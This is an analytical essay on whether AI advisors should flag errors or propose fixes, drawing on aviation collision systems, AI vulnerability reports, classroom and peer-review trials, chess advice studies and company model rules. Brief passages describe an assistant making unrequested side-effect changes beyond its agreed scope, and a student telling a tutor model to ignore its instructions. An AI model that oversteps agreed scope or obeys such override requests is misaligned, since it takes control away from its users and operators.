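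Either instruction would probably have worked on its own. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it at the moment of the collision. A TCAS that only flagged the conflict might therefore have prevented this accident, because the Boeing would have had no instruction to descend. But MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that the BFU concluded the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization gave resolution advisories precedence over controllers' instructions.

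The wider record supports keeping the instructions. The FAA booklet reports safety studies in which TCAS II caused some near collisions but reduced the total to less than a tenth of what it would have been without the system. This is a strong argument for recommending a fix when people have seconds to act and must act together, but it applies less well to most AI advisors. Collision avoidance has one agreed goal and few possible maneuvers, whereas a treasurer handling an overspend has several goals and probably a week to decide.

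### Burden: who has to make the repair

Many browsers and media applications depend on FFmpeg, free software for decoding video. In 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a security bug in FFmpeg's decoder for an old LucasArts video format. The bug affected the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 game, according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. FFmpeg's maintainers called the finding "CVE slop", a reference to the public catalog of security flaws. They questioned whether trillion-dollar companies should use AI to find faults in volunteers' code without supplying fixes. The maintainers still wrote a patch, which they presented in an October 30, 2025 post reproduced by It's FOSS.

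Google's reports also came with a deadline. BestHub's *Who Should Fix AI-Discovered Bugs?* says that in July 2025 Google's Project Zero team promised to publish a notice within a week of discovering a bug, with a 90-day window for fixing it. A public notice and a deadline put far more pressure on the recipient than a private comment on a spreadsheet does.

The dispute shows that Fagan's rule for code inspections assumed one company would pay for both finding and repairing errors. His reviewers left repairs to the author, but IBM paid for everyone's time, so it had a reason to weigh the two costs against each other. When Google finds a bug in FFmpeg, Google pays for the search and volunteers do the repair. As AI makes searching cheaper, Google can leave more repairs to other people.

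This imbalance grew much larger in 2026. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partner organizations used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives most of the counts for those projects as of May 22, and a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026) quotes the rest from Anthropic's public dashboard.

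| Vulnerabilities in open-source projects | High or critical severity | All severities |
|---|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 | 23,019 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 |
| Known to be patched | 75 | 97 |

About 14% of the serious reports, and 6% of all reports, had led to a known patch. False alarms don't explain these low rates, because reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical and confirmed 1,587 of them, just over 90%. Accurate flags can even create more work than false alarms, because maintainers have to repair real faults as well as check them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

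The backlog may look worse than it was. Anthropic was still early in its 90-day disclosure window, and it may have missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them. VulnCheck, a security company, found 18 faults that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the low number of patches weird and criticized Anthropic for not releasing the details behind it.

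Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans code and can propose fixes, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The proposed fixes may have helped, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process. Mozilla, which also works on its own product, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

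The best counterargument for flagging alone is that a stranger's patch also makes work for the maintainer, who has to read it, test it and look after it for years. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) cites research in which AI-generated contributions needed more rounds of review than human-written ones. Some maintainers also want flags as early as possible, even rough ones. Anthropic sent maintainers 1,129 reports without assessing them first, at the maintainers' request.

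A company can also contribute money or staff time to a repair without designing it. Anthropic, for example, has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project that will help maintainers process bug reports. The argument from burden therefore shows that anyone who sends flags in bulk owes the recipients some help, and a patch is one kind of help. The argument is weak when the recipient asked for the check and expected to make the repair, as the festival's treasurer did.

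### Checkability: running the fix to test the flag

A proposed fix can help show whether the flag was right. Suppose the festival's bank statement shows 1,200 euros more spending than the spreadsheet does, and the checker has flagged 20 formulas. The treasurer knows something is wrong, but not which flag explains the mismatch. If every flag comes with a corrected formula, the treasurer can try the corrections one at a time on a copy of the sheet. If the new formula in B15 closes the gap exactly, the treasurer has good reason to believe that flag and can look at the other 19 later. With flags alone, they would have to work out each repair before trying it.

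A patch can be tested as soon as it is submitted, but somebody has to turn a written comment into code first. Many software projects use services that automatically build and test a proposed change before a person reviews it, and Kamalı and colleagues cite a study that found such services in over 90% of the GitHub projects it analyzed. If FFmpeg had received a patch along with the report about the LucasArts decoder, a maintainer could have run a video that triggers the bug through the old version and the new one. If the fault appeared only in the old version, and every other test still passed, the patch would have supported the diagnosis as well as offering a repair.

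TCAS II does something similar in flight. After issuing an instruction, it keeps checking whether the aircraft will pass far enough apart and strengthens or reverses the instruction if they won't.

However, much of the benefit comes from the test, and a flag can include a test without including a fix. For example, a bug report can include a file that makes the program crash. Anthropic's reviewers confirmed each vulnerability by reproducing it, which doesn't require a patch. A fix adds some evidence about the cause, but that evidence can be misleading. A patch that made FFmpeg reject every LucasArts video would stop the crash and pass any tests that didn't include one of those videos. The treasurer could likewise close the gap by typing 19,600 over the formula. The pass rate of AI-written fixes therefore means little unless we know how thorough the tests were.

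The argument is strong for formulas and code, which people can copy, change and restore, but much weaker for decisions they can't try out first. The treasurer can't do a trial run of the festival without bursaries to see who stays home, and a doctor can't safely switch a patient's medicine just to check whether a flag is right.

### Competence: understanding a flag without being able to act on it

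Mythos Preview found a fault in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices. The fault would have let an attacker forge certificates and put up a fake bank website that looked genuine. Owners of those devices can understand this warning, but very few can repair the library. They need an update and an easy way to install it, and Anthropic urges developers to provide both.

Silverman distinguishes oversights from missing knowledge, and pointing out a problem may not be enough for someone who lacks the knowledge to fix it. A treasurer who has never written a formula may accept that B15 leaves out row 14 and still not know what to type.

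Even trained people can go wrong when advice isn't specific enough. TCAS II used to announce "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" when a pilot needed to climb or descend more slowly. The FAA booklet describes several encounters in which pilots instead increased their vertical speed and brought the aircraft closer together. A later version replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", which sometimes requires a bigger change than necessary but makes the direction clear. Both phrases are instructions, so the episode doesn't directly compare a flag with a recommendation. Still, if professional pilots can misunderstand "adjust", a beginner who knows only that something is wrong has many more ways to make it worse.

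But the people who most need a fix are also the least able to judge one. Like the FRAMER users who followed advice they didn't understand, a treasurer who can't write a sum won't notice that the suggested formula counts row 13 twice. Novices who receive only a flag at least know they are stuck and can ask for help. A plausible fix removes their reason to ask and may also remove a chance to learn, although worked corrections can teach people too.

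If a skilled person is available, the best advice for a novice may be a flag with a referral, such as "ask your accountant about B15". If nobody is available, the fault often stays unless the advisor proposes a fix. Proposing one is then better as long as a wrong fix would do less harm than the original problem. That is usually true of a software update that its maker has tested, but may not be true of advice to stop taking a medicine.

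## The case for flagging first and offering a fix later or on request

An advisor doesn't have to treat every problem the same way. The festival's treasurer may want the omitted row fixed at once but prefer to think about the overspend before seeing anyone's answer. If the grant report is due in an hour, the treasurer may want both fixes immediately. A language model can usually write a fix as soon as it finds a fault, so the designer mainly has to decide when to show it.

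The advisor can withhold its fix until the user has attempted one, so that the treasurer writes down a response to the overspend before seeing the advisor's. It can offer the fix only on request, as Excel does by keeping the repair in a menu beside the warning triangle. Or it can fix only what the user asked it to fix and flag anything else it finds. Designers use the first approach to protect the user's thinking and the third to protect the user's control over the work, so evidence for one approach is weak evidence for another.

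### Waiting for the user's own attempt

A treasurer who has already listed three responses to the overspend can compare them with the advisor's suggestion to cut the bursaries. This should reduce the suggestion's influence without withholding it from the treasurer.

The older source for this idea is Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment on cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make people think analytically when they receive advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. These features reduced overreliance significantly more than simply showing an explanation with each recommendation. Because the comparison was with explained recommendations, the experiment doesn't show how cognitive forcing would compare with a flag that comes with no recommendation.

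Two of the results pose problems for designers. People tended to perform better with the systems they trusted and liked less, so a company that chooses its design by user ratings may well choose the wrong one. People with a low need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, also benefited less, though they may be the most likely to accept bad advice without reading it.

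In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of help in an online graduate data science course. Each of the 97 students compared a faulty program with a correct one and wrote a hint for the faulty program's author without giving away the full solution. Some worked alone, some could choose to see a GPT-4 hint at any point, and the rest had to write their own hint before reading GPT-4's and revising. For the students, GPT-4's hint was a finished version of their assignment, so seeing it was much like seeing a proposed fix.

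| | Worked alone | AI hint at the press of a button | Own hint first, then the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality compared with working alone, on a 7-point scale | – | +0.75 | +1.1 |
| Hints that identified none of the mistakes | about 45% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Median time in the first week | 11 minutes | 12 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Median time in the second week | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
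| Score on the final test, out of 10 | 5.70 | 4.75 | 5.67 |

Students who wrote first produced the best hints, significantly better than those of students working alone (p = 0.01). The improvement for students with the button fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). These results don't show that waiting works better than asking, because Singh and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the two groups that had AI help. Those groups differed by about a third of a point, roughly the standard error on each estimate. The test scores, which cover only 55 students, didn't differ significantly either (p = 0.18).

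Students who wrote first may have benefited from something other than the order. They also wrote twice, and in the first week they spent more than twice as long on the task. They all saw the AI's hint, whereas about 20% of the students with the button never pressed it. A group that wrote two drafts without AI would have helped separate these explanations.

The AI's version still influenced students who wrote their own hints first. After reading it, about 52% improved their hints, but about 39% made changes for the worse, sometimes alongside improvements. One student had written a good flag, "Are you sure you are taking the right column?", but after reading GPT-4's hint, changed it to name the column to use, which gave the solution away. Another deleted a fix from their original hint, possibly because GPT-4 hadn't mentioned the mistake. Students in both AI groups also struggled to find faults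 that GPT-4 had missed, even trivial ones such as rounding to five decimal places when the assignment said not to.

GPT-4's hints were often poor, partly because the researchers wanted their quality to vary. Of the 25 hints, 12 scored 3 or lower out of 7. A current model would write much better ones. These might help the students with the button most, because they had no draft of their own to fall back on, so the advantage of writing first could shrink.

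As in the cognitive forcing experiment, the most effective design wasn't the most popular. Most students in every group said they would do such exercises again, but those who worked alone were the most eager, followed by those with the button.

### Comments on peer reviews at ICLR 2025

A much larger trial tested AI comments on finished peer reviews. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an AI conference, received 11,603 papers for its 2025 meeting, and authors at such conferences increasingly complain of short, vague reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of five language models that commented on reviews about an hour after reviewers submitted them. The comments prompted reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed them to the relevant section when the paper already answered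 their question, and prompted them to rephrase unprofessional remarks. One of the five models removed nitpicking comments, because the researchers didn't want to annoy people.

Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the comments, and the system couldn't change a review. The comments did a little more than flag problems, since "be more specific" indicates what kind of change to make, but the reviewer had to supply the content. If a reviewer writes that a paper is "not novel", an AI can only guess which earlier work they have in mind. Peer review is therefore a favorable case for leaving the fix to the person.

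The researchers randomly assigned 22,467 reviews to the feedback group and 22,364 to a control group. The system commented on 18,946 reviews in the feedback group, usually making three or four comments on each. It found 2,692 that needed no feedback, and its comments on another 829 failed automatic quality checks.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect, because the first figure leaves out reviews that were already good. But even if reviewers in the feedback group had revised none of the reviews that received no comments, the group's overall rate would have been 22.4%, more than twice the control rate.

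Reviewers who revised their reviews adopted 12,222 suggestions, about 2.4 each. Machine-learning researchers who didn't know which version was which rated the revised reviews as clearer and more informative. Being in the feedback group added an average of 14 words to a review, compared with the control group. Reviews revised after feedback grew by 80 words, but these reviewers had chosen to revise and tended to have submitted early, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference. Authors and reviewers in the feedback group also wrote longer replies to each other afterwards, and reviewers who received feedback were more likely to change their scores, though none of these results show that the scores became more accurate.

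Nearly three quarters of the reviewers who received comments left their reviews essentially unchanged. A comment that arrives after someone has submitted their work is easy to ignore, particularly close to a deadline. The trial had no group that received rewritten reviews, so it can't show that comments work better than fixes. A one-click rewrite might have led to far more revisions, but also to thousands of reviews that sounded alike and made points no reviewer had thought of.

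### Fixing only what the user asked for

General-purpose assistants often come across problems nobody asked them about. Suppose the treasurer asks an AI assistant to fix the dates in a script that copies bank payments into the spreadsheet but swaps the day and the month. While reading the script, the assistant notices that a different function rounds every payment to whole euros. That could be a bug, or the funder may want whole euros.

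*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, covers almost exactly this case. While fixing the bug a user asked about, Claude should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" any others it finds. It should mention them because the user probably wants the whole program to work. Claude would therefore correct the dates and add something like "The script also rounds payments to whole euros. Do you want that?" "Not necessarily" leaves room for judgment, so if the date fix couldn't work without a change to the other function, Claude could presumably change both.

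OpenAI's guidance leads to the same response through a stricter rule. The *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 version of OpenAI's public rules for its models, required an assistant to stay within the scope it had agreed with the user, even if going further seemed to be in the user's interest. If a broader scope would give substantially better results, the assistant had to tell the user and seek approval. Under this rule, the assistant fixes the dates, reports the rounding and asks whether to change it. A product's settings can form part of the agreement. If the treasurer has set code changes to apply automatically, the date fix goes straight into the script, but the treasurer still hasn't asked for a change to the rounding.

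OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The changes include a new default on supporting human agency and expanded guidance on side effects, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An unrequested change to the rounding would be a side effect of fixing the dates.

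Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that controlling side effects used to be a rule nobody could override and is now a default that users can explicitly override. So if the treasurer writes "fix anything else you find", the assistant can change the rounding too. The new default may make little practical difference, since users could already agree to a wider scope under the old text. Without such an instruction, the assistant would probably still report the rounding and leave it alone. If the treasurer says to keep it, the assistant can explain what might go wrong, but it shouldn't treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as the treasurer's decision.

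This restraint makes sense because a treasurer who asked about dates will check the dates, and has no reason to check whether the amounts have changed too. But when nobody is there to answer, as when the script runs overnight and sends totals to the funder, a correct flag about the rounding is no use until morning. The assistant can reduce this problem by preparing the second repair as a separate change, which the treasurer can accept or discard with one click.

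However, both companies mainly limit what the assistant does to the script, not what it recommends. An assistant could follow either document and still print the exact line of code to stop the rounding. The treasurer keeps control of the script but is just as likely to anchor on the assistant's answer. Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

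### When the fix is one click away

Offering a fix on request seems to suit everyone, because each person can choose whether to think the problem through or see the answer. A product can also set a different default for each role, as Meta did when it showed AI-written patches to the person who wrote a code change but collapsed them for reviewers.

The weakness of offering fixes on request is that users may request them out of habit. If clicking is quicker than thinking, a treasurer with 20 flagged formulas may open all 20 fixes without reading the diagnoses. The advisor then works like one that recommends fixes from the start, except that each fix takes an extra click.

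There is little direct evidence on how often people ask for a fix by reflex. In its 2025 text, OpenAI warned that asking for confirmation of trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". That warning is about approving actions rather than asking for fixes, but the reflex is similar. In the hint-writing experiment, most of the students who had the button pressed it, though the number of presses doesn't measure how many had tried the problem first.

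But the same experiment also suggests that people may not ask for help they need. Besides the 20% who never opened the AI's hint, about 17% appeared to disregard it and failed to identify mistakes it had correctly explained. Some of these students wrote good hints anyway, but many of the weaker hints identified no mistakes.

A designer could make each request take a little thought, for example by showing the button only after the treasurer has typed a guess at the cause. But that is another form of cognitive forcing, and users may dislike it for the same reasons. It seems more promising to show the fix for an omitted row immediately and save the extra step for problems that require thought, like the overspend. The treasurer would then click less often, and each click would be more likely to reflect a decision.

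### When the user needs the answer

An advisor that insists people attempt a fix themselves, or never shows them one, can fail those who have a good reason to want it, such as a treasurer who has a grant report due at midnight and doesn't need practice with formulas. Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance on Claude that the person would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. They take a different view if the person has said they want to improve. They also object to giving someone a watered-down version of a task without telling them why, so by their standard an advisor that holds back a fix should at least say so.

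Sometimes the developer, rather than the user, chooses the rule. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a developer sets up a math tutor to give only hints, and a ninth-grader tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints. That is easy to defend in an algebra class, but much harder if the user is an adult with a deadline who never asked to be taught.

A compulsory attempt can also become a formality. Singh and colleagues gave credit for completing the exercise, regardless of the hint's quality, and they suspect that some students working alone wrote perfunctory hints to collect the points. The students who had to write first took 28 minutes in the first week and 13 in the second, perhaps because they got quicker at the task or because they realized that a token draft was enough to get the AI's hint. A novice who has never written a formula can only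 write a token draft, so making them try first mostly wastes their time.

The advisor could let the treasurer skip the attempt, and it could count how often they do. Skipping it once, an hour before a deadline, is sensible. If the treasurer skips it every time, the advisor is in practice just recommending fixes, and its maker shouldn't claim the benefits of making people think first.

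## Whether people defer less to a flag than to a recommendation

People seem to defer less to a flag than to a recommendation, judging by the few experiments that compare them. But they defer less to good advice as well as bad, so whether this is an improvement depends on how often the advisor is right and how well people judge without it.

### Calling the police or sending medical help

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues tested the two designs in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), with 438 clinicians from American and Canadian hospitals and 516 non-experts. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men having mental health emergencies, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police for each one. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

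The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion, so one participant might read about a white man and another about a Black man in the same situation. They also divided participants into five groups. One group had no AI advice, and the other four had advice from either an unbiased model or a biased one, which was much more likely to suggest police help if the man was African-American or Muslim. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

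The researchers used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and biased it with only 2,000 short example sentences. GPT-2's weakness by current standards matters little here because participants saw only one line of output, which any model could have produced. A bigger difference from today's advisors is that neither the flag nor the recommendation came with a reason.

Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts were significantly more likely to call the police on African-American or Muslim men. The table gives odds ratios for the groups that had AI. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1.5 means the odds are one and a half times as high, and a ratio of 1 means they are the same.

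| Effect on the odds of calling the police | Clinicians, recommendation | Clinicians, flag | Non-experts, recommendation | Non-experts, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man is African-American, not Caucasian (biased model) | 1.54 | 1.12 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| The man is Muslim, compared with no mention of religion (biased model) | 1.49 | 0.79 | 1.72 | 0.83 |
| The biased model suggests the police | 2.82 | 0.87 | 3.82 | 0.99 |
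| The unbiased model suggests the police | 2.74 | 1.57 | 2.87 | 1.18 |

All eight figures for recommendations are statistically significant, but the only significant figure for flags is the 1.57. Adam and colleagues conclude that recommendations made fair-minded people discriminate, while flags let them keep their original judgment. Clinical experience gave no noticeable protection.

But a result that is significant in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. A rough comparison of the published confidence intervals suggests that the gap between recommendations and flags is real for religion (p is about 0.03 for clinicians and 0.003 for non-experts) but could be chance for race (about 0.25 and 0.07). The evidence that people follow flags less is stronger, with a clear gap in three of the four comparisons. The exception is clinicians with the unbiased model (about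 0.07).

The last two rows also suggest that participants avoided the biased model's influence by ignoring its flags, which barely changed their decisions. Non-experts largely ignored the unbiased model's flags too, so the flags were of little use to them. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent, but not the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, flags left clinicians room to judge the advice, but the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is only borderline significant.

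The two forms of advice differed in more than their wording. When the model didn't suggest the police, the recommendation groups were told to send medical help, while the flag groups saw no flag. The odds ratio compares these calls with the ones where the model did suggest the police. Recommendations could therefore widen the gap by pushing people toward medical help on some calls and toward the police on others, while flags mostly pushed them toward the police. Some of the extra deference to recommendations may come from getting explicit advice on every call.

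However, participants could easily infer what to do from the flag, as with the note about row 14, because their instructions were to call the police if they expected violence. It's a little surprising, then, that they followed it so much less than the recommendation. The difference might be even larger for a flag about the festival's overspend, which has several possible remedies.

Keeping one's original judgment is only good if that judgment was fair. Adam and colleagues point out that their summaries stated race and religion openly, for example by calling someone "a practicing Muslim", and that a name, an accent or a photograph might have brought out prejudices that the text didn't. A flag that preserves people's original judgments would presumably preserve prejudiced ones too, and an unbiased recommendation might do more to correct them.

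### What weaker advice costs

The clinicians' results with the unbiased model give a rough idea of the trade-off. If they would call the police about 40% of the time without the model suggesting it, the odds are 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. A recommendation multiplies the odds by 2.74, which gives 1.83, so they would call about 65% of the time. A flag multiplies the odds by 1.57, which gives 1.05, so they would call about 51% of the time.

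The flag has less than half the effect of the recommendation, whether or not the man is dangerous. If he is, the recommendation raises the share of correct decisions by 25 percentage points and the flag raises it by 11. If he isn't, needless police calls rise by the same amounts.

Clinicians can presumably tell some dangerous situations from harmless ones by themselves. Suppose that without a suggestion they would call the police on 70% of dangerous men and 20% of harmless ones, and that the same odds ratios apply to both groups. The table shows how many correct decisions they would make in 100 calls where the model suggests calling the police.

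| How often the model's suggestion is right | No advice | Flag | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77 | 74 | 67 |
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 73 |
| 70% | 73 | 77 | 78 |
| 90% | 71 | 78 | 84 |

With these numbers, the recommendation is best when the model is right more than about 61% of the time, and switching the model off is best when it is right less than about 49% of the time. The flag is best only between those two points, which is a narrow range even though people often defend it as the cautious choice.

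The range changes if one mistake is worse than the other. If a needless police call does three times as much harm as a failure to call the police on a dangerous man, flags are best when the model is right between about 74% and 83% of the time. A hospital that knows its model is right 80% of the time might then reasonably choose flags, but it should switch to recommendations if the model improves to 90%.

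These percentages depend on invented starting points and on the assumption that a flag influences people equally whether it is right or wrong. If flags prompt people to check, people should accept more of the right ones and reject more of the wrong ones, and flags would be the best option over a wider range. A spreadsheet checker that raises mostly false alarms can still be useful because the treasurer can look at the cell and dismiss the flag, whereas participants on the fictitious hotline had nothing further to look at.

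Weakening good advice is particularly harmful if people already give it too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment underweighted the AI's predictions, largely because they were overconfident about their own information. They also made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. A flag might get more effort out of such people, but they would probably be even quicker to overrule it.

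### Chess players with a very reliable advisor

*Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the advice was almost always right. (The full study is a 2025 working paper, which Poulidis lists as *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*.) About 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played complete games. In some games, an AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it told them only that the moment was critical (an "attention signal"). In the rest, they had no help.

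Recommended moves and attention signals both led to better play than no help. At the critical moment, players did best when they were shown the move, but on the following moves, without help, they made more mistakes, took longer to decide and struggled to re-engage with the game. Attention signals improved the immediate move by less, but they made players slow down and think, and the later moves improved too.

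The researchers call the decline after an action signal the "uncharted waters" effect. They argue that the advice interrupts a player's train of thought and reduces their effort, leaving them less prepared for what comes next. INSEAD Knowledge's version of the article quotes a player who "got lazy and just trusted" the moves without calculating.

An attention signal gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of an action signal, while weaker players gained less and often needed more explicit help. This fits Silverman's distinction between oversights and missing knowledge. A master who learns that a position is critical can usually work out why, so they were mostly missing a reason to look. A beginner may not know enough to find the reason even after studying the position for ten minutes.

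The comparison favors the attention signal less clearly than the uncharted waters effect might suggest, because experts apparently still gained more from seeing the move. The advice was also accurate enough that copying it was a good policy when it appeared, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether flags help people resist bad advice.

An attention signal also differs from the flags on a budget. It arrived before the player had moved, so it couldn't identify a problem with the player's choice. It showed that this position deserved more time than the others, which is valuable to know in a timed game. An advisor that flagged every third move would have been far less useful.

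### Moves that a player can't follow up

Another possible reason people play worse after following a recommendation is that the best move in a position may be best only for someone who can play the next ten moves equally well. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) developed a way of choosing advice that accounts for the player's later mistakes.

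Count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Let V(s) be the result a player can expect from position s if they continue at their own level, and let Q(s, a) be the result they can expect if they make move a first and then continue at their own level. The benefit of making them play a is

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

If the advisor can intervene only once in a game, it does best to recommend the move with the highest Q at the point where Δ is largest. An ordinary chess engine also picks the move with the highest expected result, but it assumes perfect play afterwards.

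Suppose a player's expected score from the current position is 0.5. A sacrifice would win by force, so an engine rates it at 1, but this player would probably mishandle the complications and can expect only 0.35. The engine rates a quiet exchange lower, but the player knows how to handle the resulting position and can expect 0.6. Advising the sacrifice lowers the player's expected score by 0.15, while advising the exchange raises it by 0.1.

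The researchers estimated these values with a neural network trained on 256 million positions from online games, which took the player's rating as an input. In simulations that changed a single move, advice fitted to the player beat advice from Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at every level. The advantage was over 2% for fairly weak players rated 800, but only about 0.3% for very strong players rated 2400. Stockfish's advice did better than the fitted advice when interventions were frequent, because an advisor that chooses most of the moves can follow up its earlier moves. For the weakest players, Stockfish's advice did better only when the AI chose more than half of the moves.

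Narayanan and colleagues then had 20 people play 600 games. Each game began just after one of three moves: a typical human move, Stockfish's choice or the choice fitted to the player's level. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the fitted move than after either alternative (p < 0.001). In the weakest group, the gap between the fitted move and Stockfish's was over 35%. The strongest group showed no difference, although the model had predicted one.

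These players never saw a recommendation. They took over the game after the move was made, so advice could not have made them lazy, yet the weaker ones still had trouble with the positions that Stockfish's moves produced. Some of the uncharted waters effect may therefore come from the difficulty of the positions rather than a loss of effort. How much is unclear, because Narayanan and colleagues chose positions where they expected the fitted move to be at least 20% better, and such positions may be uncommon in ordinary games.

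The problem also occurs between AI systems. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* found that traditional chess engines, built to play nearly perfect moves, were inadequate partners for weaker engines in team versions of the game.

This partly supports recommendations, because it suggests that an advisor can avoid some of the damage by recommending a fix the person can carry out. An AI that finds the omitted row in the festival's budget could propose extending the sum by one row. It could also propose rebuilding the budget as linked sheets with automatic checks, which might be better for an accountant but disastrous for this treasurer. To choose well, the advisor has to know how capable the treasurer is. A flag-only advisor doesn't need to know, because people who devise their own fix usually choose one they understand, even if it isn't a very good one.

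### Pilots and investors

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared the two designs in aviation. They had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches during which ice built up on the aircraft. Some pilots had a status display that showed where the ice was, others had a command display that showed how to respond, and the rest had neither.

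Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no display, and the command display did more harm than the status display. The study is small, but unlike in the hotline experiment, the researchers knew the correct response in advance and compared accurate with inaccurate advice. The results also suggest that a description alone can do harm, since pilots did worse when the status display was wrong about where the ice was.

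A later comparison in aviation reached a similar result. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a study by Zhang and colleagues of an AI that presented relevant information at a glance and highlighted constraints at nearby airports. Pilots accepted this support better than recommendations of a particular airport, and they overrelied on it less often. Pilots who had both kinds of help decided faster. Highlighting constraints is close to flagging problems, although the system also gathered information that a flag-only advisor would leave the pilot to find.

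Reicherts and colleagues also describe a study by Ma and colleagues that tested something even closer to an AI critic. One version of the AI recommended an answer, a second listed the features for and against each answer, and a third listed only the features that counted against the user's preferred answer. Each version had advantages and disadvantages, and recommendations weren't always the most effective. But the task was simple text classification, so users who abandoned one answer could easily find another, whereas an investor who abandons a plan has many more alternatives to consider.

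In their own experiment, Reicherts and colleagues gave 21 people a simulated trading platform with 31 funds. The participants had to build a diversified portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old who planned to invest for about ten years. They used two AI assistants:

- RecommendAI looked at the current portfolio and suggested suitable funds.
- ExtendAI asked the participant to write down what they planned to change and why. It then returned the same text with its feedback added in bold.

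ExtendAI fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better decisions, while RecommendAI offered more new ideas and took less mental effort. Participants split evenly over which assistant they preferred. This is a more encouraging result for designs that require more effort than that of the earlier cognitive forcing experiment, where people tended to perform better with the systems they liked less.

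But the two assistants differed in several ways. ExtendAI made people explain their plan before it responded, and writing out a reason may expose a gap without any AI comment. Its feedback could also include suggestions, so it didn't only flag problems. ExtendAI's advantage could come from making people go first, from tying the feedback to their reasons, or from not giving them a ready-made list of funds. A third assistant that required the same explanation and then recommended funds would help separate these possibilities. With only 21 participants, even the small difference in results needs replication.

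Deference is also hard to score in investment tasks. A participant who buys every fund RecommendAI suggests may be following it blindly, or may have no better idea of what belongs in a cautious portfolio. There is rarely one correct portfolio to compare the result with.

### Measuring the pull of a number

Anchoring is easier to measure when the advice is a number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in an image. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later while seeing an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

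A common measure in this kind of research is the weight of advice. If I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (F − I) ÷ (A − I).

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30% and the AI says 50%. A final answer of 30% gives a weight of 0, because the advice had no effect. An answer of 40% gives 0.5, and 50% gives 1. If the pathologist goes down to 25%, the weight is −0.25, which may mean they distrust the AI. If they had started at 50%, like the AI, the formula would divide by zero.

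Some researchers keep scores between 0 and 1 by dividing the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. This score doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. If the AI's estimate is 50% and a pathologist goes from 30% down to 10%, the pathologist has moved 20 points and is now 40 points from the AI's estimate, so the score is 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33. That suggests moderate trust in the AI, even though the pathologist moved away from its estimate.

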